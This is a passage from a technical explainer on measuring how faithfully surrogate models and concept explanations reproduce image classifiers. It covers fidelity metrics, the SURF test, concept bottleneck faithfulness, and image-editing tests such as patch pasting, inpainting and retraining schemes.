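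Neither measure takes account of how high the scores are. Score correlation does. Write sₙ for the surrogate's class score on image n, zₙ for the original's, and s̄ and z̄ for their averages:

r = Σₙ (sₙ − s̄)(zₙ − z̄) / √[ Σₙ (sₙ − s̄)² · Σₙ (zₙ − z̄)² ]

The correlation is high if images that score well with one model also score well with the other. It ignores differences of scale and offset. If the surrogate's score were always 2z + 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet with a threshold of zero the surrogate would accept an image that the original scores at −2. A stricter alternative is

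R² = 1 − Σₙ (sₙ − zₙ)² / Σₙ (zₙ − z̄)²

which is 1 only if every score matches, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always giving the original's average score. Burger generalises this idea by letting the user choose the model to beat. For a school-bus surrogate, that might be a model that only measures how yellow the picture is.

A surrogate for a classifier with C classes can also match the winning class while getting the others wrong. The error over all classes catches this:

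error = (1/(M·C)) Σₙ Σᵢ | sₙᵢ − zₙᵢ |

where i runs over the classes. *Unifying VXAI* lists further options, and notes that some researchers report fidelity for each class separately when some classes are rare.

### Why accuracy is a different quantity

Accuracy measures agreement with the true labels rather than with another model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) similarly distinguishes how well a model tracks the world from how well an explanation describes the model, and argues that success at one does not establish the other.

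On a yes-or-no task, two models that are each right 80% of the time may agree on every image or on as few as 60%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. In one test by Tredowicz and colleagues, the original classifier wrongly labelled 21 pictures "beagle", and their surrogate gave the same answer for 98% of them, as it should. Scoring the surrogate against the true labels would have counted these matches as errors.

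Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* shows how far the two quantities can diverge. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and, for comparison, a second linear model to the real costs.

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate against the network | 0.92 |
| Network against the real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
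| Surrogate against the real costs | 0.67 |

The network beats the ordinary linear model by 0.09, and the surrogate misses 0.08 of the variation in the network's output. These amounts are about the same, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could still miss everything that makes the network better than the linear model. The surrogate also does worse than the ordinary linear model. Least-squares fits of the two models on the same data can differ only if the network's errors have a linear pattern or a non-zero average, so part of this shortfall probably comes from copying the network's mistakes, which a surrogate should do.

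In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the models to predict Californian house prices using the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on the extremes too. The surrogate's predictions were clearly worse than the network's for middle incomes but better for high ones, which were outside the network's training range. Fidelity did not reflect this reversal, as it was about 0.65 for both groups.

Eshbaugh's data are all tables of numbers or synthetic curves, and the surrogates are linear models of the inputs. The gaps may be much larger or smaller for image classifiers, but the distinction between matching a network and matching the truth applies to any surrogate.

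### The surrogate that accepts every dog

Fidelity also depends on which images are in the test set. Suppose the original classifier recognises beagles perfectly, and a surrogate for "beagle" accepts every dog and nothing else. The test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, and 100 of the 999 classes other than beagle are dogs.

The surrogate accepts every beagle, so A/P is 100%. Of the images that the original rejects, the surrogate correctly rejects those from the 899 classes that aren't dogs, so R/(M − P) is 899/999, or 90%. Its balanced agreement is therefore 95%. The table compares this surrogate with one that rejects everything.

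| Surrogate | Equal decisions | Balanced agreement | Other dogs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every dog | 90.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 99.9% | 50.0% | 100% |

Nothing in the surrogate distinguishes beagles from other dogs, so it is not a good explanation of how the classifier recognises beagles, despite its balanced agreement of 95%. If the rejected images were all dogs, its balanced agreement would be 50%, no better than giving the same answer for every image.

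If a share q of the rejected images are look-alikes and the surrogate wrongly accepts all of them, its balanced agreement is 1 − q/2, so the failure is harder to notice when look-alikes are rarer. Tredowicz and colleagues count 19 kinds of road vehicle in ImageNet, so a school-bus surrogate that accepted every road vehicle would score about 99%.

A useful report therefore gives separate figures for the share of accepted images that the surrogate accepts, the share of ordinary rejected images that it rejects, and the share of hard negatives that it rejects. The hard negatives should include only images that the original classifier rejects, and the builder should fix the rule for choosing them before seeing the results. One such rule takes images from the five classes whose weights in the classifier's last layer are most similar to those of the class in question. Under that rule, Tredowicz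 and colleagues' beagle surrogate had a balanced agreement of 99.2% but rejected only 33.5% of the hard negatives.

It also helps to report the percentage of the surrogate's acceptances that the original shares. The any-dog surrogate accepts 101 classes and the original accepts one of them, so this percentage is about 1%. The counts matter too, because if the original accepts only 64 test images, a single changed answer among them moves the balanced agreement by 0.78 percentage points.

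Burger also found, in a different setting, that an overall score can hide poor agreement where it matters most, close to the point being explained. A small neural network separated two interlocking crescents of points, and Burger fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Measured as an improvement over a constant guess, where 1 is a perfect match, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to the point. The overall error weights each region by its share of the test points, and only about 4% of them fell close to the point being explained.

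### SURF: a common test for concept explanations

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT describe a network's features as amounts of a few concepts and give each concept an importance for each class. Testing how well such a description accounts for the network's output requires a way to compute a class score from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that nearly every method came with its own test, so nobody could compare the results. Many of the tests delete concepts and measure how much the classifier's performance falls, which has its own problems. Two others rebuild the network's features from the concepts, feed them into the network's last layer, and compare the output with the original.

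Kumar and Ahuja have three objections to the rebuilding tests. First, a person reading the explanation can't do the rebuilding in their head, so the explanation gets credit for work that the reader never sees. The test for ConceptSHAP, a method that looks for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy, trains an extra network with about a million adjustable numbers for the rebuilding. Second, neither test uses the importances, so a method could show users nonsense importances without lowering its score. Third, both tests score only one class per image.

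Their replacement is called SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness. It starts from the last layer of the network, which is linear. Leaving out the bias, the score for class i is the product of the feature vector h with a weight vector fᵢ, and this can be split into a direction and a length:

yᵢ = h · fᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖ × ( h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖ )

For example, if fᵢ = (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). An image with features (2, 1) has 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of that direction, and 5 × 2 gives the class score of 10. The last layer is thus already a concept explanation with one concept per class, in which the direction is the concept and the length is its importance. SURF treats every other explanation the same way:

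ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ(h)

Here pᵢₖ(h) is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. The formula is the general pattern-detector surrogate with importances as weights and no bias. SURF fits no parameters, so it tests the explanation using only the numbers that users see.

SURF then measures two errors. One is the error over all classes defined above, applied to the class scores. The other compares the probabilities pᵢ and p̂ᵢ that the softmax function produces from the two sets of scores:

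½ Σᵢ | pᵢ − p̂ᵢ |, averaged over the images

This is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one set into the other. If the original gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. Each error makes up for a weakness of the other. Score errors are hard to compare between networks because networks use different scales, and an error in the winning class is hard to detect among the errors in all the other classes. Probabilities have a fixed scale but depend mainly on the highest-scoring classes. They also stay the same if every score rises by 5, while the score error would include the full change.

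Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on three explanations whose ranking they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the last layer's own directions and lengths. The second replaced the lengths with random importances, and the third also replaced the directions. The network was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs.

| Explanation | ICE's test, same top class | ConceptSHAP's test, same top class | SURF, same top class | SURF, probability error |
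|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's test could not distinguish real importances from random ones, and ConceptSHAP's test rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. SURF put the three in the right order, but it uses the same formula as the last layer, so it could hardly fail to give the perfect explanation an error of zero. The middle row also shows that comparing only the top class is a weak test of agreement. With random importances, the surrogate had the same top class as the classifier for 97.5% of images but got most of the probabilities wrong.

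Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Four were ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and sparse autoencoders. The others were CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition; MCD, in which a concept can be a set of directions instead of one; and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that uses an image-segmentation model to make the concepts easier to recognise. Rank correlation measures whether the surrogate and the original put the classes in the same order.

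| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

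Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the random explanation, which scored 0.883. The ranking of the methods changed somewhat on other tasks. On face attribute prediction, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the network's answers and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%. Only two methods could run on age estimation, where the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6.

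The results are poor partly because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. The beagle concepts, for example, are never fitted to pictures of buses but must still produce sensible beagle scores for them. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know why a picture of a beagle scored high for "beagle", but it should matter to someone who wants to know why "beagle" scored higher than "basset".

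CRAFT's result may also be partly due to units, because its importances come from a sensitivity analysis and weren't designed to be multiplied by concept amounts and added up to a class score. But its rank correlation is also low, and a single change of units wouldn't alter that.

Adding concepts didn't reliably help. As the number grew, MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off, while the sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated. The other four methods gained little or got worse on at least one measure.

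SURF's formula applies only to a network's last layer, since the path from earlier layers to the score isn't linear, but its two error measures would work for any surrogate that scores all the classes. Despite SURF's name, both errors compare outputs, so they measure fidelity in the sense used here. They don't show which visual patterns a concept responds to.

### When the concepts don't match their names

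A model can also have the right outputs and the wrong concepts. In the toy bus, let w be the mean wheel response and v the mean window response, so that the class score is 5w + 10v − 3. Replace the two detectors with arbitrary mixtures, w + v and w − v. Then

7.5 (w + v) − 2.5 (w − v) − 3 = 5w + 10v − 3

The new surrogate matches the original on every possible image, but neither of its detectors corresponds to anything a person would recognise. If someone labelled them "yellow panels" and "roof sign", no measure of agreement would reveal the mistake.

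Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. These models keep a trained network's features, add detectors for named concepts such as "striped", and train a new classifier on only the detectors' outputs. If the features vary in only m independent directions, m or more random detectors generally preserve all the information in them. The new classifier can then undo the detectors' mixing of the features and reproduce the original network's answers exactly. In tests on CIFAR-100, models with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

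These models learn from true labels, so they aren't surrogates, but a surrogate with named concepts would face the same problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a detector faithful if it predicts the concept it is named after. A detector can meet this definition even if the original classifier doesn't rely on the concept.

Training such a detector requires images labelled with the concept. People rarely have these for the task at hand, so they often let a vision-language model, which relates images to text, produce the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when a detector trained on these imperfect labels is still as good as one trained on correct labels. Write c̃(x) for the generated label of image x, c*(x) for the correct one, and fⱼ(x) for the network's jth feature. The condition is that for every feature j,

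average over images of [ c̃(x) − c*(x) ] · fⱼ(x) = 0

For the usual ways of training a simple detector, the left side is proportional to the slope of the correct-label error at the point where training on the generated labels stops. If the slope is zero, training on correct labels would have produced the same detector. The slope is zero if the generated labels are right, or if their errors are unrelated to the features and so cancel out. Errors don't cancel if, for example, the labelling model adds the label "boat" to every image with water. The network has features for water, so the detector learns to detect water but is named "boat".

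They tested this on drawings of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, where the correct concepts are known. The last column of the table replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes. This rule works only if each detector detects the concept it is named after. Guessing would score 3%.

| Training of the detectors | Concepts correct | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
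|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels based on DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels based on CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| Correct labels, but on a different kind of image | 77% | 100% | 21% |

Random noise did little harm, but the systematic errors of the labelling models did a lot. The trained classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal this harm. Grounding DINO's 85% overstates its ability to detect concepts, because it often missed ones that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a detector that seldom responds will usually be right. These labelling models learned from natural photographs, so plain geometric drawings are a harsh test for them.

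The last row shows a different failure. Those detectors were 98% accurate on the abstract patterns they had learned from, but much less accurate on the drawings. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking for this by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, which requires no concept labels for the new images. The more easily the classifier did so, the worse the detectors transferred. The correlation was above 0.9, but it comes from comparing only four sets of images.

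### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

Rudin objects to explaining one model with another: "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the original model.

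Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the first step by measuring a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. A surrogate that agreed with the original on every input would compute the same function, so its shortest program would be the same length. Any surrogate that is simpler by this measure must therefore differ from the original on at least one input.

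But a long, unreadable model may compute something that has a short description. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method that turns a collection of decision trees into one tree with identical predictions. That tree equals the original in Rudin's sense, but it can still be a useful explanation because a single tree is easier to follow. So "must" is too strong in general, though it is a safe assumption for a deep image network and a short sum of patterns.

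Rao's theorem also doesn't establish how often the two models differ. They might disagree only on images nobody will ever take, and Rao shows that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there. Testing can bound the rate of disagreement. If a surrogate agrees with the original on all of 3,000 randomly drawn images, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The bound covers only images drawn in the same way. For example, the any-dog surrogate would agree with the original on every image in a test set without dogs, even though the two differ on images of dogs.

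Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that approximate explanations can help people. They cite a study in which teams of radiologists and an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the black-box system alone, and another in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They acknowledge that other studies found no benefit, or even harm. The lung study tested heat maps, so it is only indirect evidence for surrogates. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares such explanations to the simplified models that scientists routinely use, and considers them legitimate if users state their limits and test the results.

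This reply works well when a surrogate is used to describe a classifier's general behaviour or find suspicious patterns for further testing, because an occasional wrong lead only wastes some time. It works less well when the explanation must justify a decision about one person, because a low average error guarantees nothing about that case. Even then, anyone who can run both models on an image can notice Rudin's 10% of wrong answers by checking whether the models agree, and can discard the explanation when they don't.

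A surrogate can still give the right answer for the wrong reason, as in Rudin's rearrest example. Rudin considers this the more important misconception, and criticises the news organisation ProPublica for it. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, where a surrogate that predicted the same outputs as another model did not necessarily attribute them to the same parts of the input.

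Bounding the error, however tightly, does not resolve this objection. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name is more accurate for a surrogate that has high fidelity but whose patterns nobody has yet tested on the original classifier.

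## Testing the explanation by editing images

As the yellow-panel example showed, a surrogate can agree with the original classifier on every photograph and still rely on a different pattern. In a simpler case, the original classifier recognises school buses only by their windows, and the surrogate only by their wheels. If v is the mean window response and w the mean wheel response, the scores are

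original = 10v − 2  and  surrogate = 15w − 2

Suppose also that wheels and windows always occur together, with v always 1.5 times w. The two scores are then equal on every photograph, so every measure of fidelity is perfect, even on hard negatives. Painting over one of the patterns will reveal a difference that testing more photographs won't.

| Image | Windows (v) | Wheels (w) | Original score | Surrogate score |
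|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bus | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows painted over | 0 | 0.2 | −2 | 1 |
| Wheels painted over | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Both models accept an image when its score is above zero. Without the windows, the original model rejects the image of the bus but the surrogate accepts it. Without the wheels, the surrogate rejects the image but the original accepts it.

Comparing the two models' internals cannot replace testing the explanation on edited images. In language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* found that even matching mechanisms did not guarantee matching attributions.

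### How to run the test

The tester picks a pattern that contributes heavily to the surrogate's score and deletes, inserts or moves it. Deleting the pattern shows whether the original classifier's score depends on it in that image. This test can miss a pattern the classifier uses if another pattern can substitute for it. For example, if either wheels or windows are enough for the classifier to accept a bus, removing only one changes nothing. Inserting the pattern into an image that lacks it shows whether it also raises the score in new surroundings. Moving it within an image keeps the amount of the pattern constant, so a surrogate that pools over all positions should give almost the same score. If the original classifier's score changes, that classifier is sensitive to where the pattern is or what surrounds it.

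Both models must receive the same edited image. Setting the wheel detector's response to zero inside the surrogate is not equivalent to painting over the wheels, because the paint may also affect other detectors.

An edit adds something as well as removing something, for example a grey patch with sharp edges. To estimate the effect of the patch itself, the tester makes a control edit with the same shape and filling elsewhere in the image. The net effect of removing the pattern is

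(score before − score after edit) − (score before − score after control) = score after control − score after edit

If a grey patch over the road lowers the original classifier's score from 1 to 0.6, and the same patch over the windows lowers it from 1 to −2, the net effect of hiding the windows is a drop of 2.6 points. The same calculation is needed for the surrogate, since its detectors may also respond to the patch's edges.

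The control should match the edit in shape as well as area. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that a mask's shape can itself cause a network to make errors, and that removing random 16×16-pixel patches reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. A control made of scattered squares might therefore disrupt the network more than the edit does, hiding a real effect.

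*Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests how networks respond when a visual cue disappears at different layers, and it uses several controls. A sham edit runs the same editing procedure on the same region but preserves the cue. Another control changes a region just outside the cue, and a third changes five random regions of the same size. The comparison excludes images with no room for a full-size control region, because a smaller region would make the control too mild. None of the controls reproduced the pattern of changes that followed removal of the cue.

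Tests should report changes in score separately from changes in decision. If the threshold is 0, a bus image that scores 6 can lose 3 points and still be accepted, while one that scores 0.5 is rejected after losing 0.6. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports both measures for a classifier that labels the composition of photographs. When the regions that people had marked as relevant were altered, one kind of replacement lowered the class score by 1.02 points but pushed only 10% of predictions below the threshold, and another lowered it by 2.03 points and pushed 21% below. For random regions of equal area, the corresponding figures were 0.16 points and 2%, and 0.38 points and 3%. The two measures can also give different impressions of a surrogate. In deletion tests by Tredowicz and colleagues, the surrogate's score usually moved in the same direction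 as the original's, but the surrogate reproduced only 2–4% of the original's changed decisions.

### Trash cans that look like cars

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) used a BagNet to find patterns that might fool a ResNet-50, then tested the patterns by pasting them into images. They assumed access to the training data but used only the ResNet-50's outputs, as an outside auditor might have to.

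The images came from A2D2, a collection of 41,277 traffic scenes in which every pixel has a label such as "car" or "building". Rosenzweig and colleagues labeled an image "car" if at least 2% of its pixels showed cars and "no car" if at most 0.3% did, and they discarded the rest. They shrank the images to 100×160 pixels and trained both networks on these two labels. The ResNet-50 reached 97.48% accuracy on the test images, and the BagNet, with 17-pixel patches, reached 96.95%.

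The BagNet gives a "car" score to each of 198 overlapping patches in an 11×18 grid. Rosenzweig and colleagues took the patches with scores in the top 1% of the whole test set and used the pixel labels to discard any that contained part of a car. The remaining patches were candidate shortcuts. Many showed vegetation, buildings or objects such as trash cans. Edges, such as the edge of a curb, were also common.

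They then kept the images that at least one of the networks had correctly labelled "no car". They copied each candidate patch and pasted it back into the same image at each of the 198 positions, one at a time. One of these is the patch's original position, where pasting leaves the image unchanged.

| Share of "no car" images labelled "car" | Before pasting | After pasting |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 37% | 65% |
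| ResNet-50 | 10% | 20% |

The BagNet's 37% error rate is far above its ordinary rate because these images all contain patches that it scores as strong evidence for a car. Pasting doubled the ResNet-50's error rate. Images that did contain cars were almost unaffected.

Pasting any patch creates new edges, so Rosenzweig and colleagues compared the candidates with random car-free patches that had middling BagNet scores, using 96 images in all. They also altered the candidates, either by filling each with its average colour or by shuffling its pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the picture. The table gives the average number of positions, out of 198, at which pasting produced a wrong answer, with the median in brackets.

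| Pasted patch | BagNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate shortcut | 67.4 (28.5) | 20.6 (17.0) |
| Random car-free patch | 10.7 (1.0) | 11.9 (7.0) |
| Candidate filled with its average colour | 16.8 (3.5) | 8.0 (1.7) |
| Candidate with shuffled pixels | 12.2 (1.0) | 5.3 (1.3) |

The altered candidates show that edges and other side effects explain only part of the result. Shuffling the pixels reduced the ResNet-50's errors from 20.6 positions to 5.3, so most of the effect depended on what the patch showed.

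The candidates look less effective when compared with random patches, which fooled the ResNet-50 at 11.9 positions, more than half as many as the candidates did. Choosing patches with the BagNet added about 9 positions out of 198, or 4 percentage points. The candidates were more than six times as effective as random patches on the BagNet, but 1.7 times as effective on the ResNet-50. They are real weaknesses of the ResNet-50, but they matter much less to it than their effect on the BagNet suggests.

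Pasting patches at every position also showed that the ResNet-50 was most easily fooled by those in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are, and above all in the oncoming lane on the left. Patches above street level had almost no effect. The BagNet cannot represent this dependence on position because it averages its patch scores. Apart from the effects of new edges, it gives a trash can the same weight in the sky as on the road.

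The BagNet is a stand-in rather than a fitted surrogate because it learned from the true labels, not the ResNet-50's outputs. The two accuracies alone guarantee that the networks agree on at least 94.4% of the test images, and the networks can share a shortcut simply because both learned from data containing the same correlation. The BagNet's scores therefore serve only to identify candidate shortcuts, and all the evidence about the ResNet-50 comes from the pasting.

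If a pasted trash can changes the ResNet-50's prediction more often than a shuffled one, the ResNet-50 responds to trash cans, regardless of how the candidates were found. The test can't find shortcuts that the ResNet-50 learned and the BagNet did not. It also doesn't show how often the ResNet-50 relies on trash cans in unedited photographs. Measuring that would require deleting the trash cans from photographs that contain them. Rosenzweig and colleagues expect that a model fitted to the ResNet-50's outputs would find more shortcuts that transfer, but they did not test this.

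### Patterns that bring their label with them

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, searched for influential patterns directly in the original classifier. For a class such as "acorn", their method starts from one image, the canvas, and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It mixes the canvas with images of other classes, taking a share m of each pixel from the canvas and 1 − m from the other image. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

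−log(probability of "acorn" for the mixed image) + α × (average of m)

The second term, with α around 0.2, favours masks that use few pixels. Finally, the method keeps the highest-valued pixels, for example the top 5%, and attaches them to new images.

Predictive power is the share of images from other classes that the network labels "acorn" once they contain the pattern, divided by its ordinary accuracy on acorns. The table gives averages for two ResNet-50s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues tested 50 of the ImageNet classes.

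| Pattern size, share of the image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Predictive power is a ratio that can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of what the network has learned about a class. The network correctly labelled only 26% of the "chain" images, but a 5% pattern made it label about 62% of images from other classes as "chain", which gives a predictive power of 2.4.

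Many of the patterns have recognisable shapes, and some contain several copies of the object. Different canvases produced different ImageNet patterns with similar average predictive power, so a class can have many patterns that are each enough to change the classifier's answer. A surrogate that lists only one may describe that pattern correctly but omit most of what the original classifier can use.

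In one experiment with a known correct answer, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on images with a planted trigger, a small mark that always came with a particular label. Their search recovered the mark. Patterns covering 1% of the image were highly predictive on these networks but had almost no effect on ordinary ones.

A hard enough search for an edit that changes the network's answer can find a quirk of the network rather than a pattern it uses in ordinary photographs. When Zhao and colleagues let the search change the colours of the canvas as well as the mask, it no longer found meaningful patterns on ImageNet. It mostly selected pixels in the corners of the image, and for the class "bagel" these still had a predictive power of 0.82, compared with 1.00 for the normal method. Rosenzweig and colleagues reduced the risk of finding such quirks by pasting real patches without optimising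 them.

A region can also matter in its own image without being enough to produce the same label in another. Zhao and colleagues cut out the 10% of each image that Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, marked as most important and attached it to other images, where it had low predictive power. A failed insertion therefore doesn't rule out that the original classifier uses the pattern.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

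The main objection to all these tests is that classifiers learn from natural photographs, which don't include buses with grey rectangles in place of windows. The score may change because of the added rectangles rather than the missing windows.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for errors a network makes because parts of an image are blanked out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reprints the paper's example of a flatworm photograph. Blanking out parts of the photograph makes a ResNet-50 label it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether those parts are important, unimportant or random. The black squares make the picture look a little like a crossword. A small vision transformer keeps the right label or chooses a reasonable one for what remains.

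However, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows images in which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changes the predictions of both a transformer and a ResNet-50, although most of the content is still visible. Scattered pixel edits may disrupt a transformer more than missing squares do, because they damage nearly every patch it processes.

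Side effects of editing an image, such as artificial edges, can make a surrogate seem less or more faithful to the original model than it is. If the original responds to long edges that the surrogate's small detectors can't represent, the two models will disagree even when the surrogate has the right pattern. If the surrogate is built on the original's features, the edges may affect both models in the same way and make them seem to agree about the pattern.

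The choice of filling matters even for a linear model, which treats unusual inputs no differently from ordinary ones. If one input has weight 10 and value 0.1, and another has weight 2 and value 1, setting them to zero lowers the score by 1 and 2 points respectively, so the second appears more important. Adding 0.5 to each raises the score by 5 points and 1 point, so the first appears more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for linear models, the heat-map methods that score best when the test sets pixels to zero differ from those that score best when it adds random noise.

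One study compared more than 15 heat-map methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 ways of filling in removed pixels. It used the standard deletion curve, which shows how quickly the classifier's score falls as pixels are removed from the most important to the least. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the filling, so a researcher could choose a filling that favours a preferred method.

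The ranking was much steadier for the insertion curve, which starts with a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training images, so this steadiness isn't reassuring. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Pasting a patch into a complete photograph, as Rosenzweig and colleagues did, avoids the nearly blank images that make the insertion curve unreliable.

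### Filling the gap with something natural

One response is to replace the pattern with something that could plausibly be there. Inpainting models make this practical by filling a gap in a photograph with realistic content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists examples from medical imaging, where researchers replace tumours or lesions with healthy-looking tissue. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) changes LIME to fill the hidden superpixels with an inpainting model instead of their average colour. It also lets the gap extend beyond the superpixel, which should help when a leftover rim of the object would cause the inpainting model to redraw it.

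Cohen and colleagues take the most important 10% to 50% of an image, according to a heat map, and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill that region with the classifier's second-choice class. The heat map gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class, so a switch to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. This test clearly separated real heat maps from random ones, which standard deletion tests often failed to do. Its rankings also matched people's preferences better, although people may prefer a map that looks sensible to one that is faithful.

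This test suits heat maps better than surrogates. Drawing a basset's ears on a beagle removes one pattern and adds another, so the classifier's switch to "basset" doesn't show that the beagle's ears mattered. Cohen and colleagues also left out some closely related classes because Stable Diffusion can't draw them reliably, and a surrogate's hard negatives are often classes of this kind.

Picard and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the test can miss a classifier's shortcut entirely, such as recognising huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, so the score hardly changes. If the tester removes the dog, the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for a husky. An inpainting model might likewise replace a bus window with another window, so the tester has to check that the pattern is gone.

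One paper measured several fillings and found that those that removed more information also made the images less natural to the network. As a compromise, it proposes a filling computed so that the network's last layer receives values close to zero. This filling removed information better than existing ones while keeping the images more natural. But it looks different for every network, so when two models are compared, a filling that is blank for the original may contain patterns for the surrogate.

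### Do controls and retraining solve the problem?

Matched controls have the considerable advantage of leaving the original classifier unchanged, but they rely on an edit having about the same side effects in both places. A grey patch on the road and one on the side of a bus may have different side effects, because only the second might look like the blank side of a van. More specific controls help. Burgert and colleagues shuffled pieces of images, then measured the effect of the 2-pixel borders between the pieces by copying only those borders onto the intact photograph. This control was still imperfect because the added lines slightly interrupted the shapes.

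Retraining addresses the problem by making edited images familiar to the network. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every image, train a new network on the edited images, and treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation.

This test can fail in the bus example. If the windows are deleted from every training image, the new network will learn to recognise buses by their wheels. Its accuracy will stay high, which wrongly suggests that the original network didn't need the windows. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies such leftover information as the main flaw in ROAR. Some of it comes from pixels that count against a class, which survive the deletion and can still help a new network identify that class. In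 the paper's tests on three small image collections, three established heat-map methods scored worse than random deletion under ROAR.

Their remedy keeps the highest-ranked pixels, removes the rest, and then retrains only the network's final layer. This leaves the original features unchanged and takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. On the small datasets, the test ranked the methods in the order theory predicts, with integrated gradients first. On a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest reasons why the method may really fail there, but without a known correct answer, a fault in the test is hard to rule out.

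*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network on images with random parts missing, so the locations of the gaps carry no information about the explanation or the class. The test never removes more of an image than the fine-tuning did. If the fine-tuning removed up to 10% of each image and the explanation covers 30%, the test removes a random third of the explanation at a time. To check the method, Zheng and colleagues degraded good explanations by known amounts. F-Fidelity ranked the degraded explanations by quality more accurately than earlier measures did, on images, text and time series.

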